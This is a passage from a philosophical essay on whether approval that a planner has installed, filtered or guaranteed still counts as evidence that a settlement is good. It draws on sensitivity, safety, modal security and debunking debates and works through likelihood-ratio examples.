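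The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle of this kind in 1984, under the name Reflection. Let Cr₀ be a person's present degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, and Cr₁ her confidence at some later time. For any statement A, the principle is:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Under van Fraassen's Reflection principle, if someone supposes that she will later be 80 per cent confident of rain on a certain day, she should, on that supposition, be 80 per cent confident of it now. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects counterexamples. In one, from David Christensen, an imaginary drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows that she is about to take LSQ should not become confident now that she can fly. Defending a generalised version of the principle, van Fraassen (1995) wrote that most of his critics' examples resembled the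 story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair him.

Briggs argues that Reflection holds if the person is certain of two things: that she will respond to new evidence as her present views say she should, and that this evidence will be true. If she isn't certain, she should correct for the distortion she expects:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the average amount by which she expects r to exceed the confidence that true evidence would support. In one example, a magician friend named Persi will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90 per cent sure that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you will believe him completely even if he is guessing. If you end up certain of heads, the probability of heads is 0.9 plus half of the remaining 0.1, which is 0.95. So D is 0.05, and Persi's word is still excellent evidence. For LSQ, D is normally so large that predicting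 the belief leaves your present confidence unchanged.

The same correction works for other people's beliefs. Suppose an outsider is 60 per cent confident that the planner's settlement would be good, and considers the possibility that its inhabitants will become 95 per cent confident of this. If they are equally likely to become that confident whether or not the settlement is good, she should stay at 60 per cent, and D is 0.35. If instead the probability that they become that confident is 0.9 in a good settlement and 0.6 in one that isn't, her confidence should rise to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.24), or about 69 per cent, and D is about 0.26. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so she can't use it to determine which of these estimates is right.

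Often she won't know whether the planner's influence is a distortion. Briggs imagines an agnostic who expects that studying at a certain university would make her a theist. The university might ruin her standards of evidence, teach her to notice evidence she had been missing, or do some of both. The planner's schools could likewise teach children to overlook dishonest courts, or to appreciate a way of life outsiders wrongly think dull.

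### Two settlements

Suppose the planner can build a trading town on the coast or a farming village in the hills, but not both. On the earlier scale, where 60 or more is good and her inhabitants approve of anything from 20 up, the town would score 75 and the village 45, so both populations would approve. They would also both approve if the scores were swapped. Their predicted approval shows that each place would score at least 20, but it doesn't show which is better or that the village would not be good.

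Comparing approval rates doesn't show which place is better either. If 97 per cent of the villagers would approve of their home and only 92 per cent of the townspeople would approve of theirs, the villagers may have closer families, just as Mary would be gladder to have a fifth child. If the villagers' approval is adaptive, because they have no road out and have learned not to want one, we lose a reason for thinking well of the village, but that doesn't by itself show that the town is better.

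The planner would learn more by asking what each population would think of the *other* place, given an accurate description of it. Suppose people judge both places accurately, except that they add 20 points to their own out of attachment. The table shows what they would conclude for four pairs of true scores.

| True scores (town, village) | Townspeople's scores (town, village) | Villagers' scores (town, village) | Preferences |
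|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 45 | 95, 45 | 75, 65 | Both prefer the town |
| 75, 60 | 95, 60 | 75, 80 | Each prefers its own |
| 60, 75 | 80, 75 | 60, 95 | Each prefers its own |
| 45, 75 | 65, 75 | 45, 95 | Both prefer the village |

When each population prefers its own home, the planner can conclude that the true scores are less than 20 points apart, but not which is higher. When both prefer the town, the town's true score must be more than 20 points higher. Nearly all of this information comes from the villagers, who prefer the town despite their attachment to the village. The townspeople prefer their own home in three of the four rows, including one where the village is better.

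The planner could easily spoil this test. If her schools raised the bonus for home from 20 points to 40, each population would prefer its own place in all four rows. If she taught children in both places to admire trade and despise farming, both populations might prefer the town even where the village was better. Agreement between populations would be stronger evidence if no common designer had shaped them.

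The calculation also assumes that people can judge a life they haven't lived. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, points out that each person knows only one such path firsthand, and that people may belittle what they can't have or idealise it. Because they don't wish their lives had been different, they may also conclude that no other life would have been better. Even so, she thinks we can learn how two ways of life compare by talking to people who have lived each of them, if we also ask for their reasons. A villager who says she would never have met her husband in the town has explained why she is glad, but has said little about which place is better. If she says the town's hospital would be worth the noise, she is comparing the two places.

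Neither settlement exists yet, so the planner has no inhabitants to interview. She could instead talk to people in existing ports and hill villages. Because they have not been through her schools, they could tell her less about what her own inhabitants would think, but they may be a better guide to which settlement she should build.

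## Approval that was installed, filtered or merely guaranteed

The settlement's planner could ensure approval in several ways. She could drug the drinking water so that people think well of wherever they live. She could leave people's minds alone and send away anyone who complains. Or she could govern well, so that people approve of their own accord, and keep the drug in reserve in case they stop.

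In each case we can say that the inhabitants would have approved anyway, but their approval came about differently. Approval is installed if the planner causes it directly, as with the drug in the water. It is filtered if she admits or keeps only people who approve. It is merely guaranteed if people approve because life is good, but the planner stands ready to produce approval if they do not. Unless we consider how the approval came about, all three kinds fail the sensitivity condition. That looks like a mistake, because the people in the well-governed settlement seem to have judged it well.

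### Installed approval

If the drug works on everybody and nothing else affects what people think of the settlement, they would have approved of it even if it were a swamp. Their approval is as useless to an outsider as the coin tosses were to the pollster in Texas, and an inhabitant who learns about the drug has no other reason to approve.

Even so, as the history teacher's pill showed, a belief that someone else installs can still be sensitive. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged extract from his 1981 book, describes a man floating in a tank while scientists stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is floating in a tank. The belief is true, and he would not have held it outside the tank, because nobody would have been stimulating his brain. Nozick denies that the man knows where he is, since the scientists could have given him any belief, including that he was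 not in a tank. In Nozick's terms, the belief lacks adherence, because in very similar situations the man is still in the tank but doesn't believe it.

Something similar could happen in the settlement. Suppose the planner can afford the drug only while the settlement is thriving, and the settlement would not have thrived if it had not been good. Then a bad settlement would have had no drug, so the approval is sensitive. It also has adherence, because a planner who wants approval, unlike the operators of the tank, would not install the opposite opinion. An outsider who knows the price of the drug can learn something from the inhabitants' approval, just as she could from smoke rising from the drug factory, even though it would be odd to say that these drugged people know their settlement is good. They don't have to know anything, as long as their approval somehow depends on whether the settlement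 is good.

Often the drug will be only one influence among several. People see that the courts are honest, and they also drink the water. Melchior notes that Nozick allowed for beliefs with more than one source, and tested the method that outweighs the others. We can identify that method by asking what someone would believe if the methods led to different conclusions. If someone who lost her farm to a bribed judge would still approve of the settlement as long as she drank the water, the drug outweighs her experience. If she would turn against the settlement despite drinking the water, her experience outweighs the drug. In that case, where the courts are honest, the drug merely makes her more cheerful about a conclusion she would have reached without it.

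### The grandmother and the locked store

When the planner governs well and never uses the drug, the merits of the settlement cause the approval, and the drug is only a back-up. Nozick points out that a fact can cause a belief even though a back-up cause would have produced the same belief without that fact. Such a belief may have an ordinary cause and still fail the sensitivity condition.

In his best-known example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill or dead, the family would have told her he was well to spare her distress, and she would have believed them. Her belief is therefore insensitive in the plain sense, yet she obviously knows he is well because she can see him.

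Nozick's solution was to hold the method fixed. The grandmother judged that the boy was well by looking at him, and if he had been ill and she had looked at him, she would not have thought him well. Her family's lies would have given her the same belief by a different method, so they don't count against the one she used. Similarly, the inhabitants of the well-governed settlement judged it by living there without the drug. If they would have noticed had things been bad, their approval passes the revised test, and the locked store is irrelevant.

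The guarantee of approval matters to an outsider. Suppose a neighbour hears only that the grandmother thinks the boy is well. The neighbour learns nothing about his health, since the grandmother would think so either way. If the neighbour also hears that she has just watched him run up the stairs, the neighbour has excellent evidence that he is well. Similarly, an outsider can hold the inhabitants' method fixed only if she knows what it was.

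Suppose, as before, that nine in ten good settlements would win wide approval unaided, but only three in ten of the others would. Suppose also that the planner gives out the drug whenever approval falls short, and that it always works.

| What the outsider learns | Probability if the settlement is good | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone approves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
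| Nearly everyone approves, and the planner has never opened the store | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Nearly everyone approves, and the planner has opened the store | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1/7 |

If the outsider can confirm that the planner never opened the store, the approval is exactly as strong evidence that the settlement is good as it would have been with no planner. If she finds that the planner did open it, she has evidence that the settlement is *not* good, because good settlements seldom need the drug. If a survey doesn't show which happened, she has to average over both possibilities, and with these numbers they cancel out, so the approval is no evidence either way.

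### Where to put the method

Nozick's solution is less tidy than the grandmother makes it seem. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, argues that no single way of building methods into the condition handles every case. There are two obvious ways to do it:

- **Method in the "if" clause.** Take the nearest world where the belief is false *and the person uses the same method*. She must not hold the belief there.
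- **Method in the "then" clause.** Take the nearest world where the belief is false, whatever method she uses there. She must not hold the belief *by her actual method*.

Both versions give the right answer about Nozick's grandmother. Zhao then gives her such poor eyesight that she could mistake a sick child for a healthy one, so she is right only by luck. With the method in the "if" clause, her belief is insensitive, as it should be, because if she had looked at a sick boy she would have thought him well. With the method in the "then" clause, her belief is sensitive, because if the boy had been ill, she would have relied on her family's word instead of her eyes and so would not have held the belief by her actual method.

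A version of this problem arises in the settlement. Suppose the inhabitants are so inattentive that they would never notice bribery. The planner doesn't realise this, and she would have opened her store of the drug on the day a judge first took a bribe. Suppose too that people who take the drug approve only because of it. If the method goes in the "then" clause, the inhabitants' actual approval is sensitive, because in the corrupt settlement they would have approved by a different method. Without the store, their approval would have been insensitive. A planner could therefore make inattentive people's approval sensitive by buying a drug that she never uses, which can't be right.

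Putting the method in the "if" clause avoids this but causes trouble for inductive beliefs such as Ernie's about his bag of rubbish. Ernie's method includes seeing the bag go down the chute, so we have to imagine that it snagged, and his belief is still insensitive. With the method in the "then" clause, Zhao thinks the nearest world without rubbish in the basement is a more ordinary one, where Ernie was busy or the chute was closed for maintenance. In that world, Ernie would not have formed the belief from seeing the bag drop, so the belief is sensitive.

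Much of anyone's approval also rests on induction. Suppose people approve of the courts because they have watched twenty trials, all fair, and infer that the rest are fair too. Putting the method in the "if" clause means imagining corrupt courts in which the same people happen to watch the same twenty fair trials. They would still approve, so their approval is insensitive, even though twenty fair trials are decent evidence about a court.

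Zhao considers the reply that sensitivity is only one requirement for knowledge, so something else could disqualify the grandmother with poor eyesight. But philosophers adopted the sensitivity condition largely to exclude beliefs that are true by luck, and the grandmother's belief is a plain example. Another reply is that Ernie knows only that the rubbish is *very probably* in the basement. Zhao finds this implausible, because people ordinarily take themselves to know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it probably will. An outsider may find this reply easier to accept, since she only wanted to know how likely the settlement is to be good.

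It is also unclear what should count as one method. Zhao (2024), in *On Relativizing the Sensitivity Condition to Belief-Formation Methods*, argues that broad descriptions leave some of the counterexamples unresolved, while narrow ones make beliefs trivially insensitive. If the inhabitants' method is "living in the settlement and forming an opinion of it", it covers life both with and without the drug, and the locked store counts against them again. If it includes every detail of what they saw and how they reasoned from it, anyone who uses the method will approve of the settlement, whether it is good or bad.

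Becker, in *Dretskean Sensitivity and Higher-Level Knowledge* (2025), proposes asking about reasons instead of methods. He builds on Fred Dretske's 1971 idea that a reason is conclusive if it would not have been the case unless the belief were true. The grandmother's reason is that the boy looks healthy. If he had been ill, he would not have looked healthy, and it doesn't matter what she would then have believed or who would have lied to her. The test also seems to give the right result for the grandmother with poor eyesight, whose reason is not conclusive because a sick boy would have looked healthy to her too. Becker believes the approach can also help with inductive knowledge, but leaves that for another occasion.

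For the settlement, it is more useful to ask what the inhabitants' reasons for approving are, and whether those reasons would still have held if the settlement had not been good, than to ask whether they would have approved anyway. The locked store and the inhabitants' temperaments don't affect the answer. But only someone who can find out the inhabitants' reasons can answer this.

### Filtered approval

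When the planner deports everyone who complains, the claim that "the inhabitants" would have approved of a bad settlement is ambiguous. Whoever lived there would have approved, but many of them would not have been the actual inhabitants, some of whom would have complained and been deported.

The astronomer Arthur Eddington illustrated this problem with a scientist who studies sea life by casting a net. From his catch, the scientist concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. The first conclusion reflects only the size of the mesh. The second has less to do with the mesh, though small creatures without gills would also have slipped through. He measures each fish correctly, but he is wrong to treat the catch as a fair sample of the sea. An outsider who surveys the settlement makes the same mistake if she takes unanimity there as a sign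 of what people in general would think of it. She should also be careful with answers to her other questions, such as how long people wait at the hospital, because deporting people who complain will have removed many of those who waited longest.

*Epistemology of debunking II* (2026), a lecture handout, restates a more violent example from White. You arrive at a party, and the host, Adam, checks whether you believe a certain claim. You do, so he lets you in. Later you discover that he was ready to shoot anyone who did not believe it. Adam's policy explains why everybody at the party believes the claim and helps explain why you are there, but it does not explain why *you* believe it. You formed the belief before you came, and if you had good reasons for it then, you still have them.

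But suppose that you had asked around at the party, found that everyone agreed, and become more confident as a result. Once you learn about the gun, you should give up that extra confidence. The agreement was guaranteed, whatever the truth of the claim. (If you knew that Adam hated the truth and shot people for believing it, the agreement would even be some evidence *against* the claim. A host who doesn't care whether the claim is true gives you no such clue.)

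Suppose a thousand people arrive at the settlement. If it is good, nine hundred of them will come to approve of it. If it is not, only three hundred will, all of whom would also have approved of a good settlement. The planner deports everyone who does not approve, so approval is unanimous among those who remain whether or not the settlement is good, and the likelihood ratio for unanimity is one. Yet if the settlement is good, six hundred of the nine hundred who remain approve of it only because it is good.

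An outsider can recover some of this information by changing how she chooses whom to ask. If she picks Ivo at random from the original passenger list, the probability that he still lives in the settlement and approves of it is 0.9 if the settlement is good and 0.3 if it is not. Finding that he does both therefore gives a likelihood ratio of three. Another outsider who picks Ivo at random from the current residents learns nothing from his approval, because anyone she could have picked would have approved, and she would learn more by counting the empty houses.

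According to the handout, the guests don't know whether Adam ever fired his gun. If he never did, then everyone he invited believed the claim, and the agreement was genuine. Similarly, if no boat has ever taken a complainer away, the planner's threat to deport people is a back-up like the locked store. An outsider may treat the survey as honest if she can establish both that no one has left and that people didn't keep quiet for fear of the boat.

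Approval is weaker evidence if the planner selects people for their character. Suppose she uses a questionnaire to admit only the three hundred who would approve of almost any settlement. She doesn't drug or lie to them, and she deports no one. But nobody's approval now depends on the settlement's merits. The passenger list doesn't help either, since Ivo had a three in ten chance of being admitted and approving whether or not the settlement is good. The value of individual approvals as evidence therefore depends on whether the planner selects people who approved after looking around or people who would approve almost anywhere.

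### Reasons and verdicts

An inhabitant who hears about the deportations can review her reasons for approving. Perhaps she sued a friend of the planner and won, and her son got prompt treatment for a broken arm. These facts are still true and just as relevant after she learns what happened to her former neighbours, so she loses little or no evidence. The outsider knows only that the inhabitants approve, and learning about the filter takes away that evidence.

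The inhabitant loses more if she has been relying on other people's opinions herself. Suppose she once lost a case she thought she should have won. Everyone she knew was satisfied with the courts, so she decided she had been unlucky or wrong. When she learns that the dissatisfied people are gone, she should give her own bad experience more weight. People commonly use their neighbours' opinions to interpret their own lives, so filtering the population can distort judgments that seem to rest on personal experience.

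An outsider can narrow the gap by asking the inhabitants for reasons. She may be able to check the records for a reason like "The court ruled against the planner's friend in March", but she can't do that for "we approve". As she checks more reasons, she relies less on the approval, because she is assessing the settlement directly and the inhabitants are helping her know where to look.

### When the planner supplies the reasons

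A planner who can shape people's verdicts can also shape their reasons for them. This is harmless when she makes those reasons true, for example by appointing honest judges.

White's two coin examples help to sort out the other cases. In the first, scientists scan someone's brain and find a box with a coin tumbling inside it. When they poke the coin, different arguments start to seem plausible to her. Once she learns this, she can hardly go on trusting her conclusions. In the second, she tossed a coin to choose between two graduate schools, and she learned the arguments that now convince her at the one she attended. (The philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about something like this, because he suspected he would have held a different view if he had studied at Harvard instead of Oxford.) White thinks she may still have good reasons in the second case, because chance determined which arguments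 she met but did not interfere with her assessment of them.

A drug that makes any argument for the settlement seem strong is like the coin in the head, because it also affects how an inhabitant examines her reasons, however careful she is. A school that teaches children about the actual record of the courts is more like the coin outside. But unlike a coin, the planner picks whichever school leads to approval, so someone who learns that the planner picked hers has more reason to recheck the arguments. If she can still assess them properly, she may find that they are good.

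The planner can also mislead people without drugs or false statements. Suppose the courts hear a thousand cases a year, and the only newspaper accurately reports twenty, all decided fairly. Quite corrupt courts would also produce twenty fair decisions in a thousand, so the reports are weak evidence about the other 980. The newspaper selects facts as Eddington's net selects fish. If the newspaper had reported 980 fair decisions, the selection would hardly matter, because at most twenty cases could have been decided unfairly.

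Becker's question shows the problem when an inhabitant approves because the courts are honest, and believes they are honest because of what she has read. She would have read the same twenty reports if the courts had been dishonest, so her approval doesn't depend on whether they are honest, however carefully she reasons. A farmer who won his own case against the planner's friend has a reason that does depend on the court, since a corrupt judge would have ruled against him. So even in a settlement with one newspaper and one school, some people will have reasons that the planner did not supply, and an outsider should try to find them.

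If the planner's schools have changed the inhabitants' standards, an outsider who can hear the inhabitants' reasons may judge those reasons better than they can. An inhabitant might sincerely explain that she approves of the courts because a small gift to the judge gets a case heard within the week. The survey counts her as approving, but her reason is evidence that the settlement is not good.

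## The safety test for approval

To find out whether approval is sensitive, an outsider has to imagine the nearest bad settlement, even if it is very different from the actual one. Many epistemologists prefer a condition called safety, which concerns only what could easily have happened. Approval is safe if the inhabitants could not easily have approved a settlement that was not good.

The best-known defenders of safety are Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard. All three have held that a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it, but they state the condition differently, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains:

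- Sosa's version is that if she were to believe it, it would be true. This has to hold in every close possible world where she believes it.
- Williamson's version is that she could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. He doesn't think we can decide which cases are similar enough without relying on our understanding of knowledge.
- Pritchard's version is that her belief, formed in the same way, is true in all the very close worlds and in most of the other nearby ones. He bases this on an account of luck, on which someone is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses by a centimetre than if it misses by a metre.

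Suppose that in one fairly close possible world the judges take bribes and the drugged inhabitants approve anyway. Sosa and Williamson would call the actual approval unsafe. Pritchard might not, as long as such worlds are few and none is very close.

Williamson also requires that the person could not easily have gone wrong about similar matters. Clarke-Doane and Baras describe someone who works out tips by a faulty rule that happens to give the right answer for 20 per cent of $9.98. She would never get that sum wrong using the rule, but her belief is unsafe because she could easily have got a similar one wrong. Likewise, if the planner's drug also makes people admire a crumbling bridge, their approval of the settlement may be unsafe on this version of the test, even if the settlement was bound to be good.

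Safety and sensitivity are different conditions, although each is the contrapositive of the other. Sosa's version of safety is "if they approved, the settlement would be good", and sensitivity is "if the settlement were not good, they would not approve". A counterfactual can be true when its contrapositive is false. In an example from David Lewis, Olga would still have gone to the party if Boris had gone. It doesn't follow that Boris would have stayed away if Olga had stayed away, and in fact he would have gone.

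A belief can therefore be sensitive without being safe. In a case from Alvin Goldman, Mary reads her temperature from an unreliable thermometer that happens to be right. In the nearest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her belief is sensitive. But in another close world she reads the thermometer and gets her temperature wrong, so her belief is unsafe. Approval can fail in the opposite way, by being safe but not sensitive.

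### Three settlements

Imagine three good settlements, Alder, Birch and Cedar, whose inhabitants all approve of them.

In Alder, the planner chose the chief judge by drawing a name from a hat. She happened to draw an honest woman's name, but most of the other names belonged to crooks. A drug in the water makes everyone approve of wherever they live.

Birch has the same drug in its water. But a neighbouring federation appoints Birch's judges, stocks its hospital and guarantees its food, under a treaty that nobody can break. The planner has no say in any of this, and the federation doesn't care what the inhabitants think.

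Cedar has no planner and no drug. The only thing that could easily have gone wrong was a dry spring causing hunger, and hungry people would have complained.

| Settlement | Could it easily have been bad? | Would the inhabitants have approved if it had been? | Is their approval safe? | Is their approval sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Birch | No | Yes | Yes | No |
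| Cedar | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Approval is safe in both Cedar and Birch, meaning it could not easily have been wrong. In Cedar, this is because the inhabitants would have noticed if things had gone wrong. Birch's inhabitants would have approved of a swamp, and their approval is safe only because the treaty made it hard for them to end up in one. A parrot trained to repeat "this is a good place" would therefore also pass the safety test in Birch.

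This is why safe approval can be worthless as evidence. Suppose an outsider has read the treaty and is 95 per cent confident that Birch is good. The drug produces approval whether or not Birch is good, so the likelihood ratio is one and the survey should leave her confidence at 95 per cent. Suppose she is only 50 per cent confident that Cedar, which has no drug, is good. If, as before, wide approval occurs in nine in ten good settlements without a drug and in three in ten of those that are not good, the survey should raise her confidence to 75 per cent. She is still more confident about Birch, although only Cedar's survey gave her any evidence.

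Approval can also be evidence without being safe. If an unnoticed shortage of nurses could easily have left Cedar just short of being good, its inhabitants could easily have approved of a settlement that was not good. To an outsider who knew only how often such settlements win approval, their approval would still be evidence that Cedar is good, with a likelihood ratio of three.

Safety differs from low probability for a more general reason too. Williamson points out that someone who has been shot was not safe from being shot, however small the risk was. He adds that someone who is safe from being shot by each possible attacker is safe from being shot, whereas many small risks can add up to a large one. He concludes that being safe from a bad outcome means running no risk of it, in the sense that it happens in no close world.

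### Danger that has passed

Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety. In Juan Comesaña's 2005 case, Andy is giving a Halloween party and pays Judy to stand at a crossroads and send guests down the left road to his house. Andy doesn't want Michael to come. If Judy sees Michael, she will give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. One guest nearly comes disguised as Michael but decides against it. Judy tells him the party is down the left road. Comesaña thinks the guest knows where the party is, though he could easily have believed the same thing on the same basis and been wrong.

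Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, replies that the guest was in danger of a false belief only before he met Judy. By the time he asked her, he looked nothing like Michael, so he could safely believe her. Similarly, someone who almost failed to find a gas mask in time can still breathe safely once he has it on. If the planner ordered a drug for Cedar and the ship carrying it sank, the inhabitants' approval may likewise be safe, however close they came to being drugged.

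Bogardus still rejects the safety condition because of a case in which the danger has not passed. Smith reads the time, 8:22, from the world's most accurate clock. A radioactive isotope left beside it could decay at any moment and freeze the clock at 8:22. It hasn't decayed yet, so the clock is working and Smith seems to know the time, but she could easily have read the same time off a frozen clock. A defender of safety might answer that her belief is safe but not *safely* safe, because the clock was reliable, even though it might not have been. Bogardus replies that nobody would call Smith's chair a safe place to sit if the isotope could also set off a bomb under it.

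Comesaña's *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases* compares such cases with Harry Frankfurt's examples about moral responsibility. A man decides for himself to raise his arm, while a neuroscientist stands ready to make him do so if he wavers. The man is responsible, because the neuroscientist does nothing. Comesaña suggests that knowledge may similarly depend on how a belief actually came about. But he warns against concluding that counterfactuals never matter, because we may need them to say what caused the belief.

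The planner's locked store of drugs is like the neuroscientist. However an outsider defines knowledge, she can ignore the store only if she knows that nobody has opened it.

### Modal security

Clarke-Doane and Baras use both conditions in a thesis about undercutting defeaters, which they call undermining evidence. The thesis, modal security, is that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives the person reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or reason to doubt that it is safe.

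They offer two main reasons for accepting the thesis. First, evidence that doesn't suggest a belief is false can undermine its justification only by showing that the belief lacks some other important feature, and safety and sensitivity are among the most important candidates. Second, the thesis fits the standard examples. Suppose someone learns that a pill gave her a belief and could as easily have given her the opposite one. Learning this undermines her belief and also gives her reason to think it is unsafe.

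Modal security states a necessary condition for undermining, not a sufficient one. In another of their examples, a mad scientist rolls a die and will put your brain in a vat unless it lands on six. It lands on six, but you could easily have been a brain in a vat falsely believing you had hands, so your belief that you have hands seems unsafe. (One could object that a brain in a vat forms its beliefs by a different method.) Yet learning about the die gives you no reason to doubt that you have hands.

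The thesis therefore doesn't show that engineering undermines approval. News of the drug in Alder or Birch gives an outsider reason to think that approval there is insensitive, which meets the necessary condition for undermining, but she needs a further argument to conclude that the survey is worthless. The likelihood ratio, which is 1 in both places, could provide that argument. Modal security is more useful for rejecting charges of undermining. If she learns something strange about how approval arose, but it gives her no reason to doubt that approval is sensitive or safe, the thesis implies that it can't undermine her belief.

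Both conditions in the thesis matter. Suppose it mentioned only safety, in Sosa's version. An outsider who learned about Birch's treaty and drug together would have no reason to doubt that approval there was safe, so under that thesis the news could not undermine her reliance on the survey. But the survey would no longer give her any reason to think Birch is good, although the treaty would.

### The explanationist objection

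Explanationists say that modal security leaves out what matters most, which is whether a belief has an appropriate explanatory connection with the truth. Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, hold that in the standard examples a belief loses its justification because the person learns that it lacks this connection. In one of their cases, Abe tells Norma that worms are insects. Norma then learns that Abe was bribed to say it by someone who neither knew nor cared whether it was true. An explanationist can say that Norma should stop relying on Abe because the bribe explains his statement and the facts about worms do not. In the same way, the planner's drug explains people's approval of the future, and the goodness of that future does not.

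Korman and Locke also argue that nobody has found a version of modal security that is both correct and strong enough to block evolutionary debunking arguments. They accept a weak version, on which evidence undermines a belief only if it leaves the person unjustified in thinking that the belief is safe and sensitive. But debunkers can accept this version too, they say, because people's reasons for thinking that their moral beliefs are safe depend on other moral beliefs. If the debunkers' evidence undermines all of a person's moral beliefs, it also undermines the claim that those beliefs are safe.

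The same thing can happen with the survey. Suppose a defender of Birch hears about the drug and responds that the inhabitants' approval is safe because Birch's institutions are excellent and firmly established. This is a good response if she learned it from the treaty and the court records. But if her only reason for thinking the institutions excellent is that the inhabitants approve of them, the news about the drug undermines her response as well as the survey.

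A stronger version requires the evidence to give positive reason to think the belief is *not* both safe and sensitive. Korman and Locke think this is too strong. Suppose Wanda believes what Abe says about worms only because Ben has vouched for him. If she then learns that Ben can't be trusted, she can no longer rely on Abe, even though she has no reason to think he is unreliable.

Clarke-Doane and Baras had already noticed this problem and revised their thesis to allow that evidence can also undermine a belief by undermining the person's further belief that the first one is safe and sensitive. Korman and Locke reply that the revised thesis no longer blocks debunking arguments, since debunkers claim to undermine that further belief too.

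This dispute about wording matters less for engineered approval than for basic moral beliefs. A settlement could have been better or worse than it is, so an outsider who learns of an all-powerful drug has positive reason to think that approval is insensitive, meaning that people would approve of the settlement even if it were bad. The news can therefore undermine her belief even on the strong version.

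Clarke-Doane and Baras answer the explanationists' main claim by arguing that a missing connection usually matters because it is a sign of unreliability. If someone learns that she hallucinated a glass of water, she should doubt that there is one, because hallucinations are an unsafe way to find out about water. They add that an explanatory connection is no help without reliability. In their example, someone believes a truth of logic because an authority tossed a coin to decide whether it was true. Every explanation implies every truth of logic, so the explanation of her belief implies that the belief is true. But she could easily have had a false belief about logic instead.

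Critics have looked for cases where a belief is disconnected from the truth but still bound to be true. In one, Aya relies on a computer to tell her which numbers are prime. It gives her the same correct answers in every possible world. Then she learns that it has been generating numbers at random. Some philosophers think this discovery undermines her beliefs, although neither the beliefs nor the truths could have been different. Clarke-Doane and Baras doubt that the case is coherent, because a device that produces primes in every possible world isn't a random number generator. And if Aya has evidence that it is one, she has evidence that it could easily have misled her.

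### Knowledge as an achievement

Klenk (2022), in *Debunking, Epistemic Achievement, and Undermining Defeat*, argues against modal security using virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through people's intellectual abilities. On the view he adopts, a person knows something only if she reached the truth in significant part because of her abilities, much as an archer's bullseye is an achievement only if it comes from skill.

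Klenk borrows a case from Karl Schafer. A conceited prince believes he is the strongest boy of his age in Paris. He is right, but only because his father has banned stronger boys from the city and the secret police enforce the ban efficiently. The prince's belief is safe, but he doesn't seem to know it is true. His situation closely resembles that of Birch's inhabitants, with his father's ban in place of the treaty.

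In Klenk's own variation, the prince's sister believes everything in a green book because she loves the colour green. The king has made sure his mathematicians write only mathematical truths in it. Her beliefs are safe, because the king always predicts which book she will like and the mathematicians never make mistakes. They are also sensitive, though only trivially, because mathematical truths could not have been false. But she has done nothing to earn her success, so Klenk concludes that her beliefs aren't knowledge.

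He then argues that learning that a belief is not knowledge undermines the belief. If he is right, news about the princess's method could undermine her beliefs without giving her reason to doubt that they are sensitive or safe, so modal security is false.

A defender of modal security could reply that the princess should give up only the belief that she *knows* these truths. Klenk answers that she would then have to think "this is true, but I don't know whether it is", which he considers irrational. Defenders could also deny that the prince's belief is safe, since his conceit might easily have led him to a similar but false belief, such as that he was the best fencer in Paris. Klenk concedes that nobody has a good rule for which beliefs are similar enough to count, but points out that defenders of modal security face the same difficulty.

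The princess's case is less damaging if she learns the whole story. If she hears only that she trusts the book because it is green, she has reason to doubt that her method is safe. If she also hears about the mathematicians, she has an excellent new reason to believe what the book says. A courtier who knew about the king's arrangement could learn mathematics by asking her. So even if Klenk is right about knowledge, an outsider can still learn from people who have done nothing to earn their true beliefs.

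### Crates

A settlement can provide a better test than Aya's computer, because the settlement could have been bad and its inhabitants might not have approved of it. In this example, a contractor ships complete settlements in two kinds of crate. A large crate contains everything needed for good courts and a good hospital, plus a supply of the drug. A small crate contains a few tents and no drug. Without the drug, the settlers are too suspicious to approve of anything, but with it they approve of everything. The planner wants approval, but the contractor draws lots to decide which crate she gets, and she gets a large one. Its contents are so sturdy that the settlement could have turned out badly only if she had got a small one.

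The settlers' approval is sensitive, because with a small crate they would have had a bad settlement and no drug. It is also safe, because they could not easily have had the drug without the courts and the hospital. Yet the contractor's draw explains both their approval and the settlement's merits, and neither of these explains the other.

An outsider who knows how the crates are packed, but not which one arrived, should be 50 per cent confident that the settlement is good. When she hears that the inhabitants approve, she should become practically certain. A modalist, who judges these matters by what would or could easily have happened, can accept this. What the outsider knows about the crates gives her no reason to doubt that the approval is sensitive or safe, so by modal security that knowledge can't undermine her conclusion.

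An explanationist has to decide whether a shared cause is an appropriate connection. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, criticise philosophers who try to answer debunkers without claiming that moral facts explain moral beliefs or vice versa. If outsiders always needed such a direct connection, the outsider here would have to ignore the settlers' approval. That seems wrong, because people reasonably use a falling barometer to predict a storm, although neither causes the other and low air pressure helps explain both.

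An explanationist who accepts shared causes can agree with the modalist about the crates. The two may still disagree about morality, where it is unclear whether anything could link beliefs to facts as the contractor's draw does for the crates. *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke* defends one proposal for such a link, a "third-factor" account, in which something else explains why moral beliefs and moral facts match.

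If a settler learns only that the drug made her approve, she loses her reason for approving, and on Klenk's view she never knew that the settlement was good. If she also learns how the crates are packed, she can infer from the fact that she approves that a large crate must have arrived, which gives her the same good reason as the outsider to think that the settlement is good.

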